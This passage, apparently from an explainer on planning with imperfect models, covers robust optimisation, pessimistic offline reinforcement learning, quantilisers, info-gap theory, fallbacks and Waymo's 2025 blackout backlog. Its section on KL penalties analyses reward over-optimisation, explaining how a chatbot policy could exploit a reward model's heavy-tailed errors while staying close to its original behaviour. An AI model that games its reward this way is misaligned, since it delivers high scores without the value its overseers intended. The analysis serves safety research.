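A common objection to all these methods, which specialists largely accept, is that the uncertainty set is itself a guess. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026) write in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* that after more than 20 years of research on budget sets, principled ways to build them from data remain largely unknown.

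One method starts from a list of recorded cost scenarios, such as the travel times on every street at different moments, and looks for a budget set that resembles the list. The fit is measured by the factor by which the scenarios must be scaled up to cover the set, and the factor by which the set must be scaled up to cover the scenarios. In one illustration these factors are 1.18 and 1.32. The plan with the lowest worst-case cost over the set then has a worst-case cost over the recorded scenarios that is at most 1.18 × 1.32 ≈ 1.56 times the lowest any plan could achieve.

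The plans did much better than that limit. Across 500 random datasets, many were exactly optimal for the recorded scenarios. But the limit correlated only weakly with the actual result (0.33), so it is a poor way to choose between two sets. Fairbrother and colleagues also tested the method on shortest routes through Chicago's street network, with up to 1,000 recorded scenarios. Their two quick construction methods clearly beat a random search for a good set. The guarantee covers only the recorded scenarios, so it doesn't apply to traffic worse than any recorded.

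Conformal prediction uses a forecasting model's past errors to build a set of outcomes that contains the next outcome with at least a chosen probability. The planner keeps some past cases out of the model's training data and measures the forecast error on each. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, the planner makes the set just large enough to include the 90th smallest error. The next outcome then falls inside the set with a probability of at least 90%, provided the cases, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that such sets are the best form of forecast for a planner who wants a guarantee that holds with high probability.

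But a set that contains 90% of outcomes can be larger than the plan needs. In *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how much reserve power a grid should hold against errors in a 15-minute wind forecast. They compared sets sized to contain a target share of outcomes, from 70% to 95%, with sets sized so that the resulting schedule worked in that share of cases.

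On a small test grid with two wind farms, schedules based on the first kind of set worked 11.5 percentage points more often than the target, on average, and those based on the second kind worked 3.2 points more often. At every target, the cheapest schedule of the first kind cost between \$0.93 and \$1.89 more per 15 minutes than the cheapest of the second. The smaller sets contained the actual outcome about 16 points less often than the target, but the schedules still worked because a schedule can work for many outcomes outside its set.

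The second method has a weaker guarantee. The theory requires that enlarging the set never causes a new failure, but here it can, because the schedule changes along with the set. Wind records are also a time series, so the cases aren't truly exchangeable. Stratigakos and colleagues treat them as approximately exchangeable and recommend resizing the sets periodically.

The shape of a set can matter more than its size. In *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) train the shape to lower the worst-case cost of the resulting decision, then adjust the size on fresh data. They tested this on building energy-use records, with a planner that divides a budget between heating and cooling. The table shows averages over 80 random splits of the data, including regret relative to the best decision in hindsight.

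| Set | Outcomes inside | Area of set | Worst-case cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal box | 90.7% | 0.87 | 0.386 | 0.038 |
| Separate interval for each quantity | 91.0% | 0.81 | 0.279 | 0.047 |
| Learned shape | 90.0% | 1.15 | 0.236 | 0.056 |

The learned set is the largest of the three but has the lowest worst-case cost, because it extends in directions that add little to the decision's cost. Its decisions were slightly worse in practice, as the regret column shows. The true cost should stay at or below the worst-case cost about 90% of the time, so the method gives the planner a tighter guarantee but not a lower average cost. That trade-off might suit a hospital or a grid operator, but probably not a company that makes thousands of small decisions.

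Chen and colleagues' fresh data matters for the same reason as in the optimiser's curse. If the planner uses the same cases to choose the set's shape and size, the set tends to be too small. The effect was minor on the energy data, where 89.4% of outcomes fell inside the set without fresh data.

These methods make the set less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose the target percentage and decide which past data remain relevant. A defender of robust optimisation can reply that the nominal plan is also based on a guess, because its uncertainty set contains a single point. Planners can also solve the problem for several values of $\Gamma$ and compare the prices, as in the hospital's table, before choosing one.

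### Shocks outside the set

Exchangeability fails in the situations that worry planners most. A set built from last year's wind or deliveries has no guarantee after a lasting change, and a shock can fall far outside any set built from ordinary days. In the hospital's table, if all five suppliers share a port, raising the cost from 1,833 to 5,500 lowers the chance of a shortage only from 2.03% to 2.00%.

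A plan can still work when the outcome falls outside the set and the guarantee no longer applies. The wind schedules often did, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's protected antenna designs tolerated errors twenty times as large as those they allowed for. In both cases the outcomes were only somewhat worse than planned for, whereas every plan in the table delivers nothing when the port closes.

A better reply is to include the port's closure in the set. If the hospital requires a plan that survives the closure, the solver will find that no combination of quantities from these suppliers works. The hospital then knows to look for a supplier elsewhere instead of buying more from the ones it has.

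Suppose the fifth supplier can ship through a different port. The cheapest plan that withstands the closure of either port, or the loss of any one supplier, is to buy 100 units from the first supplier and 100 from the fifth, for 2,200. It runs short only if both deliveries fail, which happens for 0.25% of orders if the failures are independent. This plan costs less than half as much as buying 100 units from each of the five suppliers through one port, and its chance of a shortage is an eighth as large. But the hospital can include a port closure in the set of failures it plans for only if it knows about the port.

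## Limiting the search and distrusting the model

Robust optimisation requires someone to specify which errors a plan must withstand. This is hard with a learned world model, because its developers usually don't know where it is wrong. They can instead make the planner penalise plans that the model's training data covers poorly, or limit how far the search can move from behaviour that has worked well before.

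### Marking down uncertain plans

Suppose a warehouse robot can take its usual route or an untried shortcut. Its world model predicts a value of 100 for the usual route, with an estimated error of 5, and 110 for the shortcut, with an estimated error of 20. A planner that maximises predicted value takes the shortcut. A pessimistic planner maximises

$$V_i - \lambda u_i,$$

where $V_i$ is the predicted value of plan $i$, $u_i$ its estimated error and $\lambda$ the degree of caution. With $\lambda = 1$ the usual route scores 95 and the shortcut 90, so the robot takes the usual route. The choice changes at $\lambda = 2/3$, where both score 96.7. Shrinkage can move an estimate up or down, but pessimism only lowers it.

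*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey, explains what the planner gains. Suppose every plan's true value $\mu_i$ is within $u_i$ of its prediction, and $\lambda = 1$. If $k$ is the chosen plan and $j$ the truly best one, then

$$\mu_k \;\ge\; V_k - u_k \;\ge\; V_j - u_j \;\ge\; \mu_j - 2u_j.$$

The planner's loss is therefore at most twice the error on the best plan, however uncertain its estimates of the other plans are. A planner that ignores uncertainty has no such bound, because badly misjudging one plan among thousands can lead it to choose a bad one.

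However, a pessimistic planner avoids unfamiliar options even when they are good, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If the shortcut really is worth 110, the robot will never learn this because it will never take the shortcut.

### MOPO and its successors

Pessimism became popular in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded data without letting it try anything in the real world. Three well-known methods, MOPO, MOReL and Conservative Q-learning, date from 2020. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) trains several neural networks to predict what follows each action, then trains a policy on imagined sequences, subtracting a penalty from the reward at each step where the predictions are uncertain. This lets the policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground, whereas MOReL ends an imagined sequence once uncertainty passes a threshold.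 Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, and doesn't need a world model.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 sets of recordings from simulated walking robots. It scored higher than the same method without a penalty on 11 of them. MOPO could also learn behaviour beyond its data. Given recordings of a robot running and a new reward for jumping, it scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recording.

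The exception was a one-legged hopper whose recordings included a million steps by a fully trained policy. Copying the recorded actions scored 111.9, planning without a penalty scored 56.0 and MOPO scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also finds that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance present in its data. In theory this shouldn't happen, because uncertainty should be low wherever the expert went. But the theory requires a penalty that is at least as large as the model's error everywhere and small on the expert's path, and the penalty MOPO uses in practice is not guaranteed to be either.

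Developers also have to choose $\lambda$. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of robust learning methods, sets MOPO's coefficient to 1 for four of its six tasks, 5 for another and 37.28 for the hopper. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually find such values by running policies in the environment where they will be used. It adds that many studies do this extensively without documenting it, so published scores are often not comparable. Tuning this way also undermines the reason for using offline methods, because a hospital, for example, can't tune $\lambda$ like this if trying out treatment policies is unsafe.

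In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether the penalty is needed. In their simplest example, an agent chooses 100 times between two options, and its data cover only the first, which gives a reward half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always picks the first option. Ni and colleagues instead train an agent with a memory on many models that disagree about the second option. The agent learns to try the unknown option briefly and then settle on whichever gives more reward. This loses a little reward if the second option is worse but gains a lot if it is better.

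The full method, NEUBAY, performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets and set new records on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, which is where pessimism is the greatest disadvantage.

NEUBAY imagines sequences of 64 to 512 steps, although errors in a world model usually build up with distance. Long sequences help because a planner values a sequence by adding its rewards to a learned estimate of everything that comes later, and that estimate is especially likely to be too high. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the estimate still has 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. Versions with short sequences failed because they badly overestimated values. NEUBAY still uses estimated uncertainty to decide where to cut a sequence short, so its safeguard against model errors differs from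 MOPO's.

Trying an unknown option is reasonable when a mistake loses one payoff out of a hundred, but it is a poor policy for a robot that could break on the first attempt or a hospital that can place only one order before its supplies run out.

### When all the models are wrong together

All these methods need an estimate of the model's error, and most get it from an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement between the models as the typical measure. But if every model makes the same mistake, they agree. Suppose five models value the shortcut at 108, 109, 110, 111 and 112, and it is really worth 70. The standard deviation of their estimates is less than 2, so the penalty is small for the plan it should penalise most. Adding more models trained on the same data wouldn't help.

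MOPO's original penalty has a related weakness. It uses the largest spread that any single network predicts for its own forecast, rather than the disagreement between networks, and a network can predict a small spread around a wrong forecast. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure has no theoretical guarantee but defend it because it works well enough in their tests.

The evidence on shared errors is indirect. In Ni and colleagues' example, the ensemble's uncertainty was about ten times as large for the option missing from the data, so ensembles can detect missing data. But an ensemble might not have detected the fault in Tian and colleagues' Wall model, because any other model trained on the same mislabelled records would probably have learned the same fault.

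A developer can measure part of the problem by withholding one region of the data, training the ensemble on the rest, and comparing how much the models disagree in the withheld region with how wrong they are there. This would reveal errors that the models share because they all lack the same data, but not a fault present in all the records, because the withheld data would contain it too.

### Staying close to known behaviour

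Instead of estimating where a model is wrong, developers can keep the planner near behaviour they already trust. When they train a chatbot on a learned reward $U$, they usually maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the chatbot before this training, $\pi$ the chatbot after it, and $\beta$ the strength of the restraint. The hope is that the reward model is accurate for answers like those $\pi_0$ gives, so a small KL divergence should limit over-optimisation.

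The KL penalty restrains broad changes much more than changes to rare answers. Making a one-in-a-million answer appear 1% of the time multiplies its probability by 10,000 but produces a KL divergence of only 0.08. If the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10 points.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when this defeats the penalty. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error. The answer depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

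Their proof moves a small amount of probability to very high scores. Suppose the new policy gives scores above $t$ a total probability of $10/t$. This raises the average score by about 10 or more, however large $t$ is. The table shows the resulting KL divergence for two starting distributions. A score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed distribution and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed one.

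| Cut-off $t$ | New probability of a score above $t$ | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can raise the average score by 10 with arbitrarily little divergence, by shifting a little probability to ever more extreme scores. With the light tail, the same increase requires a divergence of at least about 7.6. If the true value is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can barely change its average. So when errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, some policies score arbitrarily well and stay within almost any KL limit, yet are no more useful than the original chatbot.

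Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Independence matters here. In one of their examples the true value follows a standard bell curve, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The highest scores then nearly all come from large errors on mediocre answers. (They give the average true value in the limit as 0. By their assumptions it should be 1, but either way it stops rising.)

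To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was very unlikely to write it. Training the chatbot to use it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35 from the chatbot's original behaviour.

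The failure the theorem describes therefore seems unlikely for these two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text and the models are small by current standards. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. But light tails don't make a reward model safe. Over-optimisation is well documented in chatbot training, and Kwa and colleagues suspect it happens because errors and true value are not independent.

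Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. A share-trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Drawing at random from the best few per cent

A quantiliser limits rare actions directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) presents it as a safer alternative to maximising when the objective leaves out things people care about. The planner starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the orders a hospital's purchasing staff might place. It ranks the actions by predicted value, keeps the best fraction $q$ and picks one at random, in proportion to its original probability.

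Let $p(a)$ be the trusted probability of action $a$, and let $h(a) \ge 0$ be its harm, which nobody has to know or measure. The quantiliser either drops an action or multiplies its probability by $1/q$, so its own probabilities $Q(a)$ are at most $p(a)/q$. Therefore

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,h(a).$$

With $q = 0.01$, a harm that the trusted distribution causes once in a million decisions happens at most once in 10,000 decisions. This bound holds even if every harmful action has a high predicted value, so the bound doesn't depend on the world model being right.

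A KL limit is much weaker in this respect. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ has a KL divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ from its trusted distribution. Another policy with the same divergence could cause the one-in-a-million harm 38% of the time.

Drawing 100 actions and taking the one with the highest predicted value also multiplies the chance of harm by at most 100, because each draw has the original chance of harm. If predicted values follow a bell curve, the action taken averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, slightly less than the quantiliser's 2.67 for the same limit on harm.

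The bound is useful only if harmful actions are rare in the trusted distribution. If one in 1,000 of the staff's orders is harmful, the limit at $q = 0.01$ is 10%, but if one in 100 is, the limit is 100% and gives no protection. Actions that were safe in the past may also be harmful now, such as orders to a supplier that has since gone bankrupt. And a planner can find an exceptional plan only if the trusted distribution contains it. If only one action in a million is good enough, the planner needs a $q$ of about one in a million to pick it reliably, and the bound then allows a one-in-a-million harm to become certain.

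Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. A planner that makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

The damage is worse when harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose two steps are harmless separately but dangerous together, and each has an independent probability of one in 1,000 under the trusted distribution, so both occur in one in a million plans. A planner that quantilises each step at 1% can take each with a probability of up to 10%, so both can occur in up to 1% of plans. If it ranks whole plans and draws from the best 1%, both can occur in at most one in 10,000 plans. But this requires a trusted distribution of whole plans, and for long tasks there may be few past examples to build one from.

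### Choosing a plan that is good enough

Satisficing means accepting any plan whose predicted value is above a threshold. This removes the pressure to find the most overrated plan, but the planner may still choose that plan. If the robot needs a value of 90, both routes qualify, and the planner may take the shortcut.

A high threshold can also make satisficing useless. Kwa and colleagues consider a planner that picks at random among the options scoring above a threshold. If the errors in the scores are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the chosen option falls back to that of an option picked at random from the whole set. A quantiliser picks in the same way, with the threshold set by $q$. Its limit on harm would still hold, but its plans might be no better on average than a random draw from the plans it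 started with.

Info-gap theory, developed by Ben-Haim, adds a rule for choosing among the plans that qualify. The planner states the lowest acceptable value $c$ and picks the plan that can tolerate the largest error before falling below it. In the simplest case, the tolerance of plan $i$ is

$$\frac{V_i - c}{u_i}.$$

If the robot needs a value of 90, the usual route can tolerate twice its estimated error and the shortcut can tolerate only its estimated error, so the robot takes the usual route. If it needs 105, only the shortcut is predicted to reach the target, and it can tolerate a quarter of its estimated error. The preference reverses at a target of 96.7, which is also the value at which the two plans tied under pessimism. Under pessimism, the robot picks the plan with the highest value left after an error of fixed size, whereas under info-gap it picks the plan that can tolerate the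 largest error and still reach a fixed value.

The rule also addresses the optimiser's curse, because a plan has zero tolerance if the planner requires the full result the model predicts. Ben-Haim shows that, under certain conditions, the plan with the greatest tolerance is also the most likely to meet the target. These conditions are met if the plans' errors follow the same distribution apart from their scale and the planner knows the relative scales. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 for the usual route and 20 for the shortcut, the usual route has a 98% chance of reaching 90 and the shortcut has an 84% chance. For a target of 105, the usual route has a 16% chance and the shortcut has a 60% chance.

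The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has attacked info-gap theory since 2006. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) proves that the info-gap rule is a special case of maximin, the much older rule of choosing the plan with the best worst case. His more damaging objection is that the rule examines only errors around a single estimate, although Ben-Haim recommends it for cases where that estimate may be a wild guess.

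In his example, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a return of 10 per unit. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the rule puts 60% into the first asset, and the plan tolerates a combined error of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the rule gives an even split, which tolerates an error of 14.1. An investor who doesn't trust either pair of estimates has no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

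*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) gives another example, which compares two plans over the whole range of possible conditions. The first works near the estimate and fails everywhere else, while the second works over most of the range but fails in places close to the estimate. Info-gap ranks the first plan as more robust.

In his reply, Ben-Haim (2010) says the analysis is not local, because it considers a family of ever larger errors, usually without limit. He accepts that a suitable maximin problem can describe any info-gap choice, but argues that the two rules need different information. Maximin requires the planner to say how large the errors could be, while info-gap requires only a target. The rules can also lead to different choices when the planner knows both. If the routes' errors could be up to half their estimated sizes, the worst cases are 97.5 and 100,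 so maximin favours the shortcut. With a target of 90, info-gap still favours the usual route.

The reply is convincing on the practical difference between the rules, since a hospital may know that it needs 90 units without knowing how unreliable its suppliers are. It doesn't answer the objection about locality, because info-gap still ranks plans only by the smallest error that could make them fail. Info-gap therefore suits a planner who has a reasonable estimate but little idea how accurate it is, and is a poor guide when the estimate is close to a guess. The dispute has not ended, and Sniedovich was still publishing critical reviews in 2022.

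The ranking also depends on how the planner measures errors. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2011) quotes a 2011 paper by the philosopher Jan Sprenger that raises this weakness. If the shortcut's estimated error were 9 instead of 20, the shortcut would tolerate 2.2 times that error with a target of 90, and the robot would take it. A pessimistic planner with $\lambda = 1$ would also switch to the shortcut, which would then score 101 against 95.

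## Replanning, reserves and fallback

The warehouse robot in the last section had to choose between its usual route and an untried shortcut before setting out. If it could go a little way down the shortcut, look, and easily turn back, the initial choice would matter much less. Recourse, meaning decisions that a planner can still change after learning more, can replace some of the protection that a fixed plan has to include from the start.

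### Waiting to decide

Suppose the hospital has two sites that will need 100 units of a drug between them next week. The northern site could need anything from 20 to 80 units, and the southern site will need the rest. If the hospital has to fix both deliveries today, it must send 80 units to each site, which costs 1,600 at a price of 10 per unit. Now suppose it can keep stock at a depot, for an extra 1 per unit, until the sites know their needs. It then sends 20 units to each site today, since both will need at least that many, and keeps 60 at the depot. This costs 1,060 and still covers every case.

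In the language of the field, today's deliveries are "here and now" decisions and the later ones are "wait and see" decisions. Adjustable robust optimisation plans for both by solving

$$\min_x \left( c^\top x + \max_{z \in Z} \; \min_{y \in Y(x,z)} \; q^\top y \right),$$

where $x$ stands for the first decisions and $c$ for their costs, $z$ is an outcome in the uncertainty set $Z$, and $y$ stands for the later decisions, with costs $q$. The set $Y(x,z)$ contains the later decisions that would still work after $x$ and $z$. In ordinary robust optimisation, the planner has to fix $y$ before learning $z$.

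*Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) explains that the first decisions must leave at least one workable later decision for every outcome in the set. Sending 90 of the 100 units north today would break this condition, because it would leave only 10 for the southern site, which will need at least 20. *A Machine Learning Approach to Two-Stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) reports that delaying some decisions can also make an otherwise impossible problem solvable. If the supplier had only 150 units, no fixed plan could guarantee enough for both sites, but the plan with a depot needs only 100.

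The problem is hard to solve because $y$ must specify a response to every possible outcome. One method starts with a short list of outcomes and finds the best first decisions for those. It then searches for the outcome in which these decisions do worst, adds it to the list and repeats. A faster method allows only responses that are linear in the outcome. If the northern site needs $d$ units, the depot sends it $d - 20$ and sends the southern site $80 - d$, which is the best possible response here. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) reports that linear rules are optimal or nearly optimal in many practical cases, including inventory management.

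Two-stage stochastic programming has the same structure but minimises the average cost instead of the worst-case cost, which can lead to a different plan. Suppose the hospital's cheapest supplier fails 5% of the time, and the hospital can then buy emergency stock at 20 per unit. Ordering all 100 units from that supplier and buying emergency stock only if it fails costs 1,000 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 1,100 on average, compared with 1,375 for the plan that survives the loss of any one supplier. But if the supplier fails, the total bill is 3,000, so a planner who minimises the worst case would still choose the protected plan. The option to buy emergency stock is also useless if a closed port blocks both that stock and the supplier's deliveries.

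### Planning again after every step

Model predictive control uses recourse at every step by planning again after each action, as the cooling controller and the object-handling robot described at the start do. Each time, the planner solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(\hat{x}_k, u_k), \qquad \hat{x}_{k+1} = f(\hat{x}_k, u_k),$$

where $\hat{x}_0$ is the latest observation, $f$ the model, $\ell$ the cost of a step and $H$ the number of steps it looks ahead. It then applies $u_0$ and discards the rest.

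Suppose a controller has four hours to cool a room from 26°C to 22°C. Its model predicts that each unit of cooling lowers the temperature by 1°C, but the real figure is 0.8°C. A fixed plan of one unit an hour leaves the room at 22.8°C. A controller that replans every hour, spreading the remaining drop evenly over the hours left, applies 1, 1.07, 1.17 and 1.41 units and ends at about 22.3°C. It gets closer to the target without correcting its model, because each observation shows how far the room still has to cool.

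Errors that recur in every plan are harder to remove. Suppose the model predicts the effect of cooling correctly but omits the sun, which warms the room by 0.5°C an hour. If the controller applies just enough cooling each hour to reach 22°C according to the model, the room will always end the hour at 22.5°C. The controller can fix this by adding its last forecast error to its next forecast. But if the thermometer reads a degree too low, the readings will match the forecasts while the room stays at 23°C, so the controller can't detect the error.

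Replanning also can't undo an irreversible step, such as Zillow's contracts to buy homes or the hospital's payment to a supplier that has disappeared. Two-stage planning protects against harm from such steps only in the outcomes the planner included in the set.

A recoverable failure can become irrecoverable if the planner detects it too late. A hospital might expect a delivery in eight days, have enough stock for ten and need four days to get emergency supplies. If it discovers on the due date that the delivery has failed, it will go two days without stock. If it calls the supplier on day three and learns of the problem then, emergency supplies can arrive before stock runs out. Checking early can therefore help more than finding a better emergency supplier.

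Frequent changes also burden the people who carry out the plan. Suppose courier software reassigns parcels to save 10 minutes of driving, but two drivers must each spend 15 minutes meeting to swap them. The change wastes 20 minutes overall. If the software's objective includes the time spent switching, it will keep the old plan unless the new one saves more time than the switch takes. Managers can also freeze the next few days of a roster so that staff can rely on it, though this gives up some savings.

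### Reserves and triggers

Recourse requires reserves, such as spare stock, time or staff. A shared reserve can be much smaller than separate ones when needs are independent. If each of ten hospital wards independently needs an extra nurse on 5% of days, two spare nurses are enough for all ten wards on 98.8% of days. But a shared reserve is more vulnerable than separate reserves to a shock that affects all its users at once. If an outbreak causes every ward to need an extra nurse, two nurses can help only a fifth of them.

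The planner also needs a rule for abandoning the plan when its assumptions fail. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a walking robot with a separate balancing policy as its fallback. A neural network estimates how close the balancing policy could bring the robot to standing still within three seconds. The balancing policy takes over if the robot is predicted to end up too far from standing still, or if the situation is too unfamiliar for the estimate to be reliable. Feng and colleagues set the threshold well short of the point at which recovery becomes unlikely, because a later handover might not prevent a fall.

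An earlier trigger causes more false alarms, and these matter most when failures are rare. *OGAM* (2026) tested a monitor that stops a robot policy when the policy's attention is not on the right object. Reworded instructions made between 8% and 52% of runs fail across four policies. The monitor stopped 87% to 100% of the failing runs and 3% to 5% of the successful ones. If only 1% of 10,000 tasks would fail, a monitor that caught 90% of failures and wrongly stopped 4% of successes would make 90 correct stops and 396 false ones, and someone would have to deal with all of them.

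A trigger also has to monitor the right quantity. *OGAM*'s monitor mostly missed failures in which the robot attended to the correct object but failed to grasp it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that checking a vehicle's immediate safety is insufficient, because a faulty command can be safe at every moment and still cause the trip to fail. Adding a check on the whole mission raised a simulated driving policy's success rate under such faults from 28% to 75%, though each method had only 36 runs.

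### A simple fallback for a robot arm

Once a trigger fires, the fallback can be another sophisticated planner or a simple rule. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, compared the two on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a policy that turns pictures and written instructions into movements. When the arm fails, it often just slows down or hovers.

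Sheng and colleagues tested a fallback for a robot arm. A monitor raised an alarm if a run had lasted longer than most successful runs and the arm had nearly stopped. A small neural network, trained on successful rescues, then moved the arm for 40 steps and handed control back. On each of four tasks, they compared 972 pairs of runs, one with the fallback and one without, starting from the same scene.

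On a task of hitting a block with a hammer, the learned fallback raised the success rate from 54.0% to 67.5%, a gain of 13.5 percentage points (95% interval 9.4 to 17.7). No gain was detected on the other three tasks. The table shows the results on the hammer task when the learned movement was replaced with something else.

| Response | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Pause, or make one fixed movement | Under 2, could be chance |
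| Learned corrector, after an alarm | +13.5 |
| Return to an earlier position, after an alarm | +14.9 |
| Return to an earlier position, at a fixed time | +15.3 |
| Replan with full knowledge of the simulator's state | About −15 |

The scripted return moves the arm back to where it was 120 steps earlier and lets the policy try again. Sheng and colleagues found no detectable difference between this and the learned corrector, but the results were too noisy to establish that the two are equally good. The first and last rows are based on about a third as many runs as the others, and the team did not save the paired results for the last row, so they treat it only as evidence of the direction of the effect.

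The most useful precaution was to rerun the policy from the same scenes with no fallback. Of the runs that originally failed, 63.5% succeeded with the corrector, but 43.2% succeeded on a plain rerun because the policy's actions are partly random. Attributing every success to the fallback would make its effect look about three times as large as it is.

These results cover one policy in simulation, and the fallback helped on only one task in four, but they are still a good reason to test a simple retreat before building anything more complex. A retreat needs a useful position to return to, and it can't help if the arm has already knocked the object off the table.

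### When every car asks for help at once

Many systems hand over to a person when they are unsure, which works only if someone is free to answer. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had too few people free on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power outage. The outage also caused a surge in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting and added to congestion.

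Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 800 cars and ten staff who can together answer 600 requests for help an hour. If each car requests help once every four hours, the staff receive 200 requests an hour, and the company appears to have three times the capacity it needs. If a blackout then makes every car request help every ten minutes, 4,800 requests arrive per hour and the backlog starts to grow by 4,200 an hour.

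The growth slows because a waiting car sends no new requests. Staff release 600 cars an hour and each drives for ten minutes before its next request, so eventually only about 100 cars are moving and the other 700 are waiting about 70 minutes each. Doubling the staff would still leave 600 cars waiting, and clearing the backlog would take 80 staff. Alternatively, the company could change the software so that each car sends at most one request every 80 minutes, which ten staff could handle.

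The real backlog was much milder. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes ordinary traffic delays as well as stops at dark signals. Three weeks earlier, at a regulatory conference, Waymo had declined to disclose the number of stops.

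According to the filing, some traffic signals were out by noon, but requests did not far exceed their usual volume until about 5 pm. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. By then it had been calling some cars back for nearly three hours because the facilities where it would park them had also lost power.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's account, documents 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because suspending the service did not clear the streets. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including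 the one at the substation.

SFMTA cautions that its records can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but SFMTA found at least four such incidents.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. That seems right, since it is reasonable for a single car to ask for confirmation at a dark signal. Waymo says it introduced these checks early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. But requests from hundreds of cars are not independent when the cars depend on the same power grid. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too, which could have slowed communication with staff, though Waymo doesn't mention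 this. In some places robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that staff who help each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context, so they send fewer requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it can respond sooner. These changes should help in another blackout, but they mean cars will cross more dark signals without a human check, and they may do nothing for an earthquake that causes a different kind of confusion.

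At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described better training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would increase capacity. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had put the number of remote assistants on duty worldwide at about 70 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That figure is for February, so it doesn't show how many were on duty during the blackout.

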